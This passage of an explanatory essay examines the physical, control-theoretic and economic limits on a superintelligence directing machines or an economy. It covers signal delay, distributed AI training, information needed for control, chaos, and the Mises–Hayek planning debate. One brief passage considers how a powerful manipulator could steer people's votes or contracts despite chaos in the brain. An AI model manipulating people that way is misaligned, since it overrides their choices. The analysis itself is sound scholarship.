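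Sandberg's paper describes a hypothetical computer called Zeus, a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Its processors form a layer only 1,350 metres thick, because the long-distance wiring between them fills the rest of the sphere. Zeus could perform up to 10⁴⁹ operations a second, but at its working temperature of 4 degrees above absolute zero it can radiate only about ten gigawatts of heat. That limits it to one bit erasure per 40 million billion operations, so nearly all of its computation would have to be reversible. Its S is about 40 billion, so a processor that requested data from the other side would wait tens of billions of its own cycles.

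Faster parts make this worse. Chronos, another of Sandberg's designs, is a sphere of about 100 kilometres with its matter packed to nuclear densities. It is tiny compared with Zeus, but its components are so fast that S rises to 3 × 10²⁰. S is the measure of spread that matters to a mind, so Chronos is in effect more spread out than Zeus.

The designer therefore has to choose between a small, tightly synchronised mind and a much larger collection of parts that think independently and occasionally share results, as today's teams of AI agents do. The small mind's total capacity depends on how much power and cooling will fit into the space.

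Sandberg suggests a middle way, based on how people react quickly despite having slow brains. Low-level systems handle most perception and movement on their own, and slower high-level systems step in when needed. The person still feels like a single agent. A larger mind might add more levels, with the top one deciding only rarely. That seems plausible for a mind whose parts share the same goals and mostly do routine work. It seems less plausible when the parts have to settle something new and urgent together, because the top level can't act on information that hasn't reached it.

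### Consistency against response time

Designers of ordinary distributed computers have dealt with this for decades. Suppose offices in London and Tokyo sell from the same stock, and each receives an order for the last turbine at the same moment. Each office can check with the other before answering, which takes about a tenth of a second through fibre, or more than a minute and a half of thinking time for the thousandfold mind. Or each can answer immediately, and they may sell the same turbine twice. If the cable breaks, an office that always checks first can't answer at all.

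This is the idea behind the CAP theorem, named after consistency, availability and partition tolerance, which the computer scientist Eric Brewer put forward in 2000. When the network splits, a system has to give up either consistency (everyone sees the same record) or availability (everyone gets an answer). Intelligence can't remove this trade-off, but it can make it matter less often. For instance, the company could give each office its own turbines to sell and move stock between them overnight. But the centre would then no longer make each decision, which also bears on whether AI could direct an economy.

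### What distance does to AI training

In conventional training, every chip works from the same version of the model. After each batch of text, the chips pool their corrections and all update before the next batch begins. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) explains that developers want the machines in a single building because these exchanges are so frequent.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a training run could get in three months. In their simplified model, each batch passes forwards and backwards through 100 blocks of layers, which takes 400 matrix multiplications one after another. Each multiplication needs at least 9 microseconds, partly to start the calculation and partly to pass on results. A batch therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds however many chips the developer owns, and three months allows about 2.2 billion batches. With 4 million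 tokens in a batch and 20 training tokens for each of the model's adjustable values, the largest possible run is about 2 × 10³¹ operations. Chips start to stand idle while they wait for data in much smaller runs, from about 10²⁸ operations. That was about 100 times the largest run in 2024, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected developers to reach it in roughly three years.

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, because the ceiling depends on the square of both the delay and the batch size. If developers could use batches ten times larger, the ceiling would rise a hundredfold. If each of those exchanges had to cross 1,000 kilometres of fibre, the ceiling would instead fall by a factor of about 300,000, to slightly less than the largest run of 2024. Under the paper's most optimistic assumptions, the ceiling is 3 × 10³⁶ operations, and a run of that size would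 use more energy than the world consumes in a year.

Developers get round this by exchanging less data. In a method called DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"), each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends only the net change to a central hub, which combines the changes and returns the result. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reported that Google had trained a model with 12 billion adjustable values across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In a simulation with eight data centres, the paper's method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for conventional training.

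The accompanying paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026), applies the CAP theorem to training. Conventional methods prioritise consistency, so one broken chip can stop all the others. With 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, a chip fails every 26 seconds on average. In a simulation of such a cluster, the chips did useful work 58% of the time under the best conventional method and 88% of the time when divided into eight separate groups.

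In one of their experiments, they trained a small model on eight groups of chips that ran at different speeds. When the hub waited for all eight, the model averaged 54.4 on text tests and 37.6 on image tests, but the chips did useful work only 84% of the time. When the hub went ahead as soon as one group reported, no chip stood idle, but merging too few reports at once lowered the scores to 51.4 and 25.7. Waiting briefly for more groups brought the scores back to 55.3 and 37.0, still with no idle time.

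Copies of a model can also diverge. In Reddy's *A Link Budget for Learning* (2026), four simulated sites trained a tiny model over 1,000 kilometres of imperfect fibre. Transmission errors raised the model's final loss by 0.8% after 40 rounds, but by 28.6% after 640, because each site had received slightly different updates. Sending every site an exact copy every ten rounds cut the increase to 0.9%. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* requires only approximate agreement between sites, which lets developers keep chips busier if they accept somewhat less stable training.

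All this evidence comes from models much smaller than the leading ones. *Detection of dark compute* uses a simulator to estimate that splitting a run across a few well-connected sites adds only trivial computation, but says the exact overhead at the largest scale is unknown. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) warns that researchers have mostly compared loss and paid less attention to how well the finished models perform tasks. But *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites results in which the method improves relative to conventional training as models grow. Distance within a continent therefore seems unlikely to stop anyone from training one large model. The method still has a centre, because the hub keeps the official version of the model.

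### On Earth and in space

Bremermann's, Lloyd's and Bekenstein's limits won't constrain anyone on Earth this century, but Landauer's might. If chips kept doubling their energy efficiency every two to three years, which isn't guaranteed, they would approach Landauer's limit some time after 2060. Reversible designs could then take them past it.

Power is already a constraint. Lagonsin gives limits on power, land and permits as the reason for linking distant data centres. The planet sets a looser limit, because nearly all the electricity that computers use ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. Computers drawing 1% as much power would use about 60 times as much energy as the world does now, and their heat would warm the planet more than half as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide. That is enough power to run 1.7 trillion H100 chips. A superintelligence on Earth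 could therefore become enormous before it had to either stop growing or heat its surroundings.

On Earth, signal delay limits how a very fast mind can be built more than what it can control. Such a mind could not think as a single unit across continents, because it would wait a few minutes of its own time for each signal. But that wait is only a fraction of a second on the clock, which hardly matters for directing ships, factories or power stations, because they respond far more slowly.

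*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* reports that DiLoCo tolerates delays of several seconds per exchange, so delay alone might not keep a data centre on the Moon out of a training run. Mars is too far away for a mind on Earth to supervise anything that changes within the hour. A question sent to the nearest star would take eight and a half years to answer, which is 8,500 years of thought for a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a human, so any system there would have to govern itself. Gravity also limits the size of a computer in space. Sandberg calculates that one made of solid diamond would start to collapse under its own weight at a radius of about 9,760 kilometres.

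## How much information does it take to control something?

A mind with plenty of processors and fast links can still know too little about something to control it. Engineers and mathematicians have worked out the minimum information a controller needs, and that minimum applies to both a thermostat and a superintelligence.

### A response for every disturbance

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out one of the earliest of these results, the law of requisite variety, in the 1950s. Suppose a town's demand for electricity may rise by 0, 1, 2 or 3 units, and an operator can respond by adding 0, 1, 2 or 3 units of supply.

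| Demand rises by | Add 0 | Add 1 | Add 2 | Add 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | balanced | 1 over | 2 over | 3 over |
| 1 | 1 short | balanced | 1 over | 2 over |
| 2 | 2 short | 1 short | balanced | 1 over |
| 3 | 3 short | 2 short | 1 short | balanced |

An operator with all four responses can balance the supply every time. If the control panel has only two buttons, "add 0" and "add 2", the operator can at best hold the results to two, "balanced" and "1 short". Skill can't get this down to one. All the entries in a column differ, so the operator has to switch to a new column in each row to keep getting the same result, and there are only two columns. In general, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c different results. If V is the variety of each, meaning the number of possibilities expressed in bits, then

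V(results) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

Here that is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* subtracts a further term, K, for buffering, meaning anything that absorbs disturbances without anyone reacting. A battery that covers a shortage of one unit would make "1 short" as good as "balanced". K would then be one bit, and two buttons would be enough.

The operator also has to find out how much demand has risen, so the capacity of the link carrying that information limits control. Ashby set an exercise about a general facing ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's ten signallers can deliver 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the divisions' ten million. Even with perfect intelligence, the general could dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day. Ashby concluded that a dictator's power to regulate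 a country amounts to that of one person. Subordinates can add their own responses, but those are not the dictator's decisions. The link would limit an AI system in the general's place much less, since a gigabit connection carries ten million bits in a hundredth of a second.

### What a controller gains by looking

Some controllers act without looking. A hand brake works in the same way whatever the car is doing, and engineers call this open-loop control. A closed-loop controller measures the system first and chooses its action accordingly. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much the measurement can help:

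ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C).

The left side is the entropy, or uncertainty, that a controller can remove from a system by observing it. ΔH(open) is the most it could remove without observing the system, and I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system's state, X, and the controller's state, C. Each bit the controller learns therefore lets it remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

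A dial with eight equally likely settings has three bits of uncertainty. The dial goes all the way round, and a controller can turn it by any number of clicks. If the controller doesn't look at the dial first, every setting is still equally likely after the turn, so it removes no uncertainty. If it learns only which half the pointer is in, it can turn the dial four clicks when the pointer is in the far half and leave it alone otherwise. The pointer then always ends up in the near half, which leaves four possible settings, so one bit of information has removed one bit of uncertainty. The controller needs all three bits to bring the pointer to a chosen setting every time.

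Unreliable measurements are less useful to a controller. Touchette and Lloyd give the example of a system with two states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it. With a perfect sensor, the controller gains one bit and can always produce a 0. If the sensor is right 90% of the time, the mutual information is 0.53 bits. The controller then produces a 0 90% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the final state.

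But some actions work without any measurement. If the dial has a pin that stops it at the last setting, turning it seven clicks towards the pin will bring it there from any starting position, which removes all three bits of uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, calls such actions many-to-one because they force many starting states into few final ones. As in Landauer's argument about erasing a bit, the uncertainty moves into the controller or the surroundings. A powerful actor could control people this way, for example by closing every road but one, without knowing where anyone meant to go.

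Removing uncertainty is necessary for control but not sufficient, because a controller can hold a system in the wrong state. The bound also gives every bit equal weight, although one bit about whether a reactor is overheating is more useful for controlling it than a thousand bits about the colour of its paint.

### Keeping up with growing errors

The dial stays where the controller leaves it. Many systems don't: a broom balanced on a hand tips further the longer nobody corrects it. The data-rate theorem gives the information needed to keep such a system in check. It applies to linear systems, in which a deviation twice as large has effects twice as large. Mathematicians can describe the behaviour of a linear system with a set of numbers called eigenvalues. The magnitude of each eigenvalue λ is the factor by which one kind of deviation grows or shrinks at each step. Deviations with a magnitude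 below 1 die away by themselves. Those above 1 are unstable, and a controller can keep them bounded only if it receives more than

Σ log₂|λ| bits per step, summed over the unstable eigenvalues.

Kawan and Yüksel (2019), in *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, explain the reasoning behind such results. A controller with n bits of information can tell apart at most 2ⁿ situations, so it can choose between at most 2ⁿ actions. The range of possible states keeps expanding, and the faster it expands, the more actions the controller needs to choose from to bring every part of the range back to where it should be.

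Suppose the error in one quantity doubles each second, and a new random shock of up to size B is added every second. If the error is between −C and C, a second later it could be anywhere between −2C and 2C, plus the shock. With two possible messages, "too high" and "too low", the controller can halve the range, so the maximum error is C + B. That isn't quite enough, because the maximum error still grows by B every second. With three messages, the maximum error becomes ⅔C + B, which settles at 3B.

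This agrees with *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018). They proved that if an error grows by a factor of *a* at each step, the controller needs ⌊*a*⌋ + 1 possible messages to choose from per step, where ⌊*a*⌋ is *a* rounded down to a whole number. One yes-or-no answer per step is enough for any factor of at least 1 but less than 2, and they note that many realistic systems fall in this range. Their method also handles occasional enormous shocks. When the controller loses track of the system, it searches ever larger ranges until it finds the system again.

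For the error that doubles each second, the theorem requires more than log₂ 2 = 1 bit per second. A channel of 10 bits per second, a sixth of the low estimate for conscious human reasoning, can send any of 1,024 different messages each second, which is enough to keep the error within about 1.002B. No channel could guarantee an error smaller than B, because each new shock arrives after the measurement.

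With a thousand such quantities, the controller needs more than 1,000 bits per second, because each unstable eigenvalue adds to the required rate of reliable bits. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* proves this for noisy links too. The 10-bit channel supplies 1% of the required rate. If the controller divides it equally, each error doubles every 1.01 seconds instead of every second, which is barely an improvement. It would do better to control nine of the quantities and abandon the other 991, since even ten would need more than 10 bits per second.

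However, how fast errors grow matters as much as how many quantities need controlling. If each error doubled once a week instead of once a second, the same slow channel could control slightly more than six million quantities. A gigabit link could control nearly a billion quantities whose errors double every second. Many things an economic planner would want to control, such as stocks of steel or the number of trained nurses, go wrong over weeks or years. For those, link capacity is unlikely to be the main problem.

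Kostina and colleagues showed that a constant delay does not change the minimum number of messages, but it does make the errors larger, because they keep growing while the message is in transit. With three messages and no delay, the doubling error stays within 3B. With a ten-second delay, the same scheme can only keep it within about 4,100B, which an engineer might still call stable but few people would accept.

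The basic formula also leaves out some effects of noise on the link. Shannon's codes make errors rare by spreading a message over a long stretch of time, but an unstable system's deviations grow during that delay. The first part of *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that on many noisy links, even ones with enough capacity, very large deviations can't be made as rare as the designer would like.

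### Chaos as a limit on prediction

A chaotic system is one in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. The growth that forces a controller to keep receiving bits also makes a forecaster's original measurement go out of date. Touchette and Lloyd demonstrate the connection with the logistic map, a one-line formula that produces chaos. If uncertainty about the map grows by a factor of 2^λ per step, a controller needs at least λ bits per step to hold it in place. (Here λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the usual measure of how chaotic a system is.) A forecaster who measures once and then only calculates loses λ bits of knowledge at every step. The forecast remains useful for

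T = (1/λ) log₂(largest acceptable error / initial error).

Because of the logarithm, each tenfold gain in precision adds the same amount of time, 3.3/λ steps. If errors double every three days, measuring ten times as precisely adds ten days. Adding another ten days requires measurements a hundred times as precise as the original ones.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) analyses a ball bouncing between three round discs near the top of a pinball table. The discs have a radius R of 2 centimetres and are L = 5 centimetres apart. A ball that arrives slightly off course hits the curved edge at a slightly different angle, and the error grows on the way to the next disc. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R, which is 5. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, enough to miss a disc completely. A launcher accurate to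 a millimetre makes about two bounces predictable, and making it ten million times more precise adds only ten more. Beyond that, quantum mechanics prevents further gains, because fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its speed less certain.

Weather may be even harder to predict, because adding detail to a model may extend its forecasts only up to a fixed limit. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains a 1969 argument by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz that forecasts of small eddies go wrong faster than forecasts of clouds, which go wrong faster than forecasts of whole storms. Suppose that a model divides the atmosphere into boxes and gives good forecasts for seven days. Halving the size of the boxes would add 3.5 days, halving it again would add 1.75, and so on, so even infinitely small boxes would give only 14 days. Selz and Craig's *Can AI‐Based Weather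 Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* describes simulations in which tiny disturbances likewise reach the largest weather patterns after about two weeks.

Palmer wrote that nobody knew whether this fixed horizon follows rigorously from the equations of fluid flow, and linked the question to the Navier–Stokes prize problem, which was then unsolved. The 2026 proofs that these equations can break down don't by themselves establish a two-week limit for ordinary weather.

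AI forecasts now match traditional ones in skill, but that doesn't show they have overcome the limit. Palmer reports an earlier test in which Selz and Craig made the starting errors a thousand times smaller. Small-scale errors then grew rapidly in physics-based models, as Lorenz expected, but not in the AI model. The AI model had been trained on records whose fine details were already almost as wrong as they could be, so the records contained no examples of this kind of growth. Using the model to estimate how much forecasts would improve with better instruments could therefore give an overly optimistic answer.

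### Why more thinking can't replace measurement

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) imagine a superintelligence with unlimited memory and computing power that still has to obey physics. It could not predict a chaotic system for long, because it could never measure the system's starting state perfectly. They think a superintelligence could do little better than humans both at easy tasks such as tic-tac-toe and at tasks so hard that nobody can do them well.

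If the positions of two pinballs differ by less than a camera can detect, both produce the same picture. Any calculation that starts from that picture gives the same forecast for both, but after enough bounces one ball goes left and the other goes right. The forecast is therefore wrong for at least one of them, however long the computer works on it. More generally, processing a measurement can never increase its mutual information with the thing measured.

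That still leaves a lot of room for intelligence to improve predictions. Most forecasters don't extract everything their data contain, and a better one could combine sources nobody had thought to combine and work out which measurement to make next. A coin toss is random to a spectator but may be predictable to a robot with a high-speed camera, as a commenter points out in the LessWrong discussion of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, though the robot's advantage comes mostly from the camera.

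Heninger and Johnson also accept that chaos often has predictable statistics. For example, we can look up how often it rains in Oxford in April, even though we can't predict whether it will rain there on a given day next spring. They add that in some systems the statistics also shift unpredictably, so even a forecast of averages may fail.

### Controlling what nobody can predict

Critics of the pinball argument reply that prediction and control are different. Heninger himself says that professional players keep the ball away from the chaotic part of the table by trapping it with a flipper and aiming for ramps that return it safely. A reviewer in the same discussion quotes Gwern as saying that professionals can play for days without losing a ball, limited mainly by fatigue. So the 12-bounce limit is correct but has little bearing on how high a player can score.

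The data-rate theorem helps to explain this. Each bounce multiplies the error by 5, which uses up log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of precision. To predict 12 bounces, a forecaster needs 28 bits at the start, which means measuring the ball's position to within the width of an atom. A controller that could nudge the ball between bounces would need only a little over 2.3 bits each time, which an ordinary camera could supply.

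Often only a few features of the world matter to a controller. One critic imagines an agent with two options, where one leads to total chaos and the other to the greatest possible reward. The agent always takes the second, so it never needs to learn anything about the first. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* similarly suggests that a capable planner would look for plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. Errors in a nonlinear system may grow quickly in some states and slowly in others, and in Kawan and Yüksel's mathematics, the information a controller needs depends on how much time the system spends in each. A controller therefore needs less information if it keeps the system in states where errors grow slowly.

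A controller can also reshape the system. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which normally swings chaotically but stands upright and still if its base vibrates fast enough. The vibration is the same whatever the pendulum is doing, so this is open-loop control. One of the pinball critics gives hurricanes as a larger example. A government that can't predict or steer them can change its tax and insurance rules decades ahead so that fewer people build on the coast.

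Local devices can make fast corrections. The plasma in an experimental fusion reactor is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but high-speed controllers hold it in place without being especially intelligent. The same critic observes that speed, good prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another. If each of the thousand quantities has its own regulator with a sensor beside it, the 1,000 bits per second never have to reach the centre, which can use its 10 bits to change a target now and then. But the centre then no longer knows or decides most of what happens. It also has to watch for trouble that no single device can detect, such as a hundred warehouses that each react sensibly to a shortage but together order too much.

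Short forecasts can often replace long ones. *Prediction* (Millner and Heyen, 2021) uses an economic model of a decision-maker who adjusts to a changing environment, and finds that short-run predictability can matter more than long-run predictability, even when adjusting is costly. Palmer describes how forecasters run about 50 slightly different simulations, and relief agencies send food and medicine ahead once the chance of a disaster passes a threshold. Relying on short forecasts works well for sending supplies but less well for building a dam, which nobody can move when the forecast changes.

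*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* also objects that if unpredictability made effective planning impossible, humans couldn't plan either. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks chaos rules out superintelligence, but Heninger and Johnson make a weaker claim, and say that many tasks leave ample room to exceed human ability. How much predictable structure people have yet to discover is an open question that chaos theory can't settle.

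### People and economies

Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate. The evidence in AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) is mixed. Single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically. In one small network from a guinea pig, a bit of information about its state went out of date in 5 to 10 milliseconds. In the human brain during an epileptic seizure, this takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal brain activity show chaos or noise.

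The data-rate theorem implies that a few bits per second might be enough to steer the simple chaos of a seizure, so the information rate would not be the main difficulty. AI Impacts concludes that complete control of a brain would need precise microscopic inputs inside it, more than once a second. But a manipulator rarely wants complete control. It may only want someone to sign a contract or stay at home on election day, and some human behaviour is predictable long in advance. Chaos therefore seems to make people's votes much less difficult to control than their exact thoughts.

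The counting arguments are the ones that carry over best to economies. A planner that receives n bits can choose among at most 2ⁿ courses of action, whatever the bits describe. It also cannot respond to a difference between two towns if their reports are identical. Errors that grow on their own, as in a bank run, still need faster reporting than errors that fade.

The exact formula carries over less well, because no economy is linear. Kawan and Yüksel stress that in a nonlinear system, holding steady near one point is a fundamentally different problem from recovering after a large shock, so success in normal times may be poor evidence of success in a crisis. The basic theorem also assumes that the controller knows how fast errors grow. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) relaxes this assumption for systems with uncertain parameters,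 and *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) does so for a system that grows unpredictably. Even these models start from a known list of quantities to watch, whereas an economy keeps producing new goods and new kinds of failure.

The theorem also concerns only whether errors stay bounded, a weak standard that an economy always short of a fifth of its bread would meet. A planner who wanted to use resources well would need more than this minimum of information, including what people would give up to get the bread.

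The largest difference is that shocks in the theorem don't respond to the controller, whereas people do. AI Impacts finds some evidence of chaos in traffic and financial markets, but warns that its authors have little expertise at this scale and that the market results deserve scepticism. If someone found a pattern in share prices, traders would exploit it until it disappeared. A factory manager who expects next year's quota to depend on this year's report has a reason to understate what the factory can do, and a faster link to the planner would not correct that report.

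## Why have economists doubted that one planner could direct all resources?

Even if every factory manager reported honestly and every report arrived immediately, a planner would still have to decide what to do with everything it controlled. Economists have argued for more than a century about whether anyone could do this well without markets.

### Mises and the missing prices

Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, assumed that some trade would continue in a socialist state. Citizens would receive coupons for consumer goods and could swap them, so a beer drinker might trade a soft drink ration for more beer. If people regularly swapped one cigar for five cigarettes, the authorities would learn how much they valued each. Money could also circulate. But the state would own all the ore, machines and factory buildings, so these would have no market prices.

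Mises thought this would be a disaster because most factories make things for other factories. His example was a proposed railway. Building it would use up iron, coal, machinery and labour, and running it would make some goods cheaper to transport. To find out whether the gain is worth the cost, somebody has to add up tonnes of iron and hours of work in a common unit. Market prices supply that unit. (Mises admitted that they leave things out, such as the beauty of a waterfall that a waterworks would spoil, but he thought people could weigh those things directly.)

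Some socialists proposed measuring value in hours of labour instead. Mises replied with an example of two products. Product P takes eight hours of direct work and two units of a raw material, while product Q takes nine hours and one unit. Each unit of the material takes an hour to extract, so both products take ten hours in total. But P uses twice as much of the material, which matters if the material is scarce. If people would work three more hours to get one more unit, P uses resources worth 14 hours of work and Q uses resources worth 12.

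Mises concluded that "Socialism is the abolition of rational economy," but he accepted that planning could work in some cases. The head of a self-sufficient household can oversee all of its production. An economy in which nothing changed could keep repeating the arrangements it had inherited from a market. A city waterworks can use prices from the private market around it. None of these exceptions would help a state that owned everything in a changing world.

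In *Why a Socialist Economy is "Impossible"*, Salerno takes this to mean that such an economy is impossible, not just inefficient. Mises's railway example suggests a weaker claim, because he wrote that the state would still decide whether to build the line, but on "vague estimates". He also conceded that planners might value a means of production by working out what they would lose without it, though he denied that they could turn such values into money prices.

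The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found a way to do something very similar in 1939. Suppose a planner has 100 days of labour and 150 bars of steel. A plough takes one day and two bars, and a bed frame takes one day and one bar. The planner values a plough at 4 points and a bed frame at 3. The best plan is to make 50 of each, for 350 points. With one more bar of steel, the planner could make one more plough and one fewer bed frame, for 351 points, so a bar of steel is worth one point. By the same reasoning, a day of labour is worth two points. Economists call these figures shadow prices. Although nobody has bought or sold any steel, the planner can use them to judge whether a new way of making ploughs would be an improvement.

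Capital goods can therefore be priced without a market in them, but this requires full data on resources and methods of production, and somebody has to choose the 4 and the 3. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues, 2026) begins to restate Mises's economics in formal logic, but it doesn't prove that no procedure could solve the planner's problem, and leaves that for future research.

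### Lange's planning board

The Polish economist Oskar Lange thought planners could find the right prices by trial and error. Jacek Kochanowicz describes the scheme in an introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay. Consumers buy what they like in a free market. A Central Planning Board sets a price for every input and tells managers to produce as cheaply as they can at those prices, expanding output until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for. The board then raises the price of steel if factories want more than the mills supply, and lowers it if steel piles up.

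For example, suppose that at a price of p, factories order 100 − 2p tonnes and mills supply 3p. At a price of 10, orders are 80 and supply is 30, a shortage of 50. If the board raises the price by a tenth of the shortage, to 15, the shortage halves to 25. The next increase, to 17.5, halves it again, and the price approaches 20, where orders and supply are both 60. The board can do this without knowing anything about how to make steel, but it does need some idea of how strongly people react to prices. If it raised the price by half the shortage, the price would jump to 35, then fall to −2.5, and keep swinging more widely each time.

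Lange thought that incomes would be more equal under a planning board than in a real market, because nobody would live off capital, and that investment could follow long-term plans. He credited Mises with making socialists take the problem seriously.

Hayek replied in 1940 that the scheme gave managers no clear reason to follow the rules. The board would need many inspectors to check each manager's costs, and they would also have to work out whether some method the manager had not tried would have been cheaper. Mises had raised the question of motives in 1920, when he argued that a bonus would not make the head of a state enterprise behave like the head of a company, who usually owns shares in it or hopes to. Hayek added that trial and error suits standard goods better than ships or specialised machines, which factories often make to order.

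### Hayek and scattered knowledge

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no single mind ever has all the facts needed to find the best use of resources. He granted that if one did, the problem would be a matter of pure logic, and that such a mind would give each scarce resource a numerical index, much like Kantorovich's shadow prices.

Hayek was concerned with knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. Someone in a workshop knows that a machine is idle, or that a colleague has a skill nobody is using. Such facts rarely reach a central office, because statisticians have to lump together items that differ in quality and location, and a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

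But the person on the spot also needs to know something about the rest of the economy. In Hayek's example, a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin. The price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin or switch to substitutes without knowing which had happened. He compared the price system to a telecommunications system in which each producer watches a few dials. He did not claim that it works perfectly, and he noted that it works less well when prices are slow to change.

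Most of the examples in Hayek's 1945 essay are facts that anyone can put into words, such as "this machine is idle until Thursday". That fact is useless by Friday and may not have been worth reporting in 1945, but a cheap sensor could report it today. People often summarise Hayek's argument instead as one about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but cannot readily put into words or data. A welder may hear that a joint is going wrong without being able to explain how, and that skill is harder to transmit than the fact that a machine is idle.

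The case against central planning therefore includes at least three objections. Planners may be unable to do the calculations, they may be unable to get the knowledge, and people may have reasons to mislead them. Faster computers would help only with the calculations. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) gives a modern example of the difference between the other two. In a software company, a developer may be willing to raise a concern and a manager willing to listen, yet what the developer knows still doesn't influence the decision. Rewarding honesty would do little for that company, but it might help a planner a lot if factory managers were hiding their spare capacity.

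### How much information prices save

Leonid Hurwicz, and then Mount and Reiter (1974) in *The Informational Size of Message Spaces*, expressed mathematically Hayek's claim that prices reduce how much people need to know. In their models, each person knows only their own tastes and possessions. Someone announces a list of prices and proposed trades, and each person checks their own part, then accepts or rejects the list.

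With K people and L goods, the announcement needs K(L − 1) numbers. It contains L − 1 prices, because one good serves as the unit for the rest. Each trade takes L − 1 numbers, because a person's budget fixes the amount of the last good. The announcement can leave out one person's trade, since that person takes the other side of everyone else's. The total is therefore

(L − 1) + (K − 1)(L − 1) = K(L − 1).

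For 1,000 people and 100 goods, that comes to 99,000 numbers. Mount and Reiter proved that, roughly, no other procedure reaches an equally efficient result with smaller messages. Jordan (1982), in *The Competitive Allocation Process Is Informationally Efficient Uniquely*, added that among procedures that leave nobody worse off than before and meet some technical conditions, only the price system reaches such a result with so few numbers. *The Unique Informational Efficiency of the Competitive Mechanism* (2004) extends the minimum to economies with production.

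The saving can be modest, however. Jordan compared the price system with a rule that maximises one measure of total welfare. That rule needs KL numbers, or 100,000 in this example. If everyone's tastes followed Jordan's simple formula, people could fully describe their tastes and possessions to the centre in 199,000 numbers, about twice as many as the price system needs. The saving is large only when tastes or production methods are too complicated to describe briefly.

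The theorem also does not specify who announces the prices, so Lange's board could do it. As Segal (2006) explains, the theorem concerns the numbers needed to verify that an allocation is efficient, not the rounds of adjustment needed to find one. It also assumes convexity, which roughly means that any mixture of two workable plans also works. This assumption excludes most economies of scale and any good that comes only in whole units.

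The problem becomes much harder when the value of one item depends on which others come with it. To an airline, a take-off slot in Madrid may be worthless without a landing slot in Rome, so it has to value combinations of slots. With L different items, there are 2^L − 1 combinations. In *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, Nisan and Segal (2006) proved that any procedure that always finds the best division between two parties must, in general, reveal a price for every combination.

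Settling for less than the best allocation doesn't necessarily help. Selling everything as one lot to the higher of two bidders guarantees at least half the greatest possible value. The table shows the minimum number of bits any procedure needs in the worst case to guarantee more than half, and how long a link carrying a billion bits per second would take to send them.

| Items | Combinations | Bits needed to guarantee more than half | Time to send them |
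|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 252 | less than a millionth of a second |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 155 million | 0.16 seconds |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 3.7 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 3.2 trillion years |

Nisan and Segal wrote that no human or machine could send the billion numbers needed to give a value for every combination of 30 items. A fast link can now send them in about half a minute, but no human bidder could come up with a billion valuations. With 100 items, there are so many combinations that better machines make no practical difference.

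These results apply to markets as much as to planners, because they cover any exchange of messages, even when everyone tells the truth. In many cases, an auction with a separate rising price for each item can't guarantee a result very close to the best one without an enormous amount of communication. Nisan and Segal's work therefore gives no reason to prefer markets to planning. It does support part of Mises's case, because a planner that found the best allocation would have found a set of prices in the process, even if it didn't call them prices.

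Some cases are easy. If the items are substitutes in a strict sense, one price per item is enough. If they are identical, the procedure can get very close to the best division using a number of bits that grows only logarithmically with the number of items. The problem is hard when the value of one item depends on having many others and nobody knows the pattern in advance.

Central planning is even harder when people may lie to the planner. Reiter and Reichelstein (1988), in *Game Forms with Minimal Message Spaces*, found that a procedure generally needs larger messages if it must work even when people report whatever serves their own interests. Economists have designed payments that make it in each person's interest to be honest, by charging people for the effect of their reports on everyone else. But Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*,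 points out that these payments guarantee honesty only in specific settings.

### Planning as a set of equations

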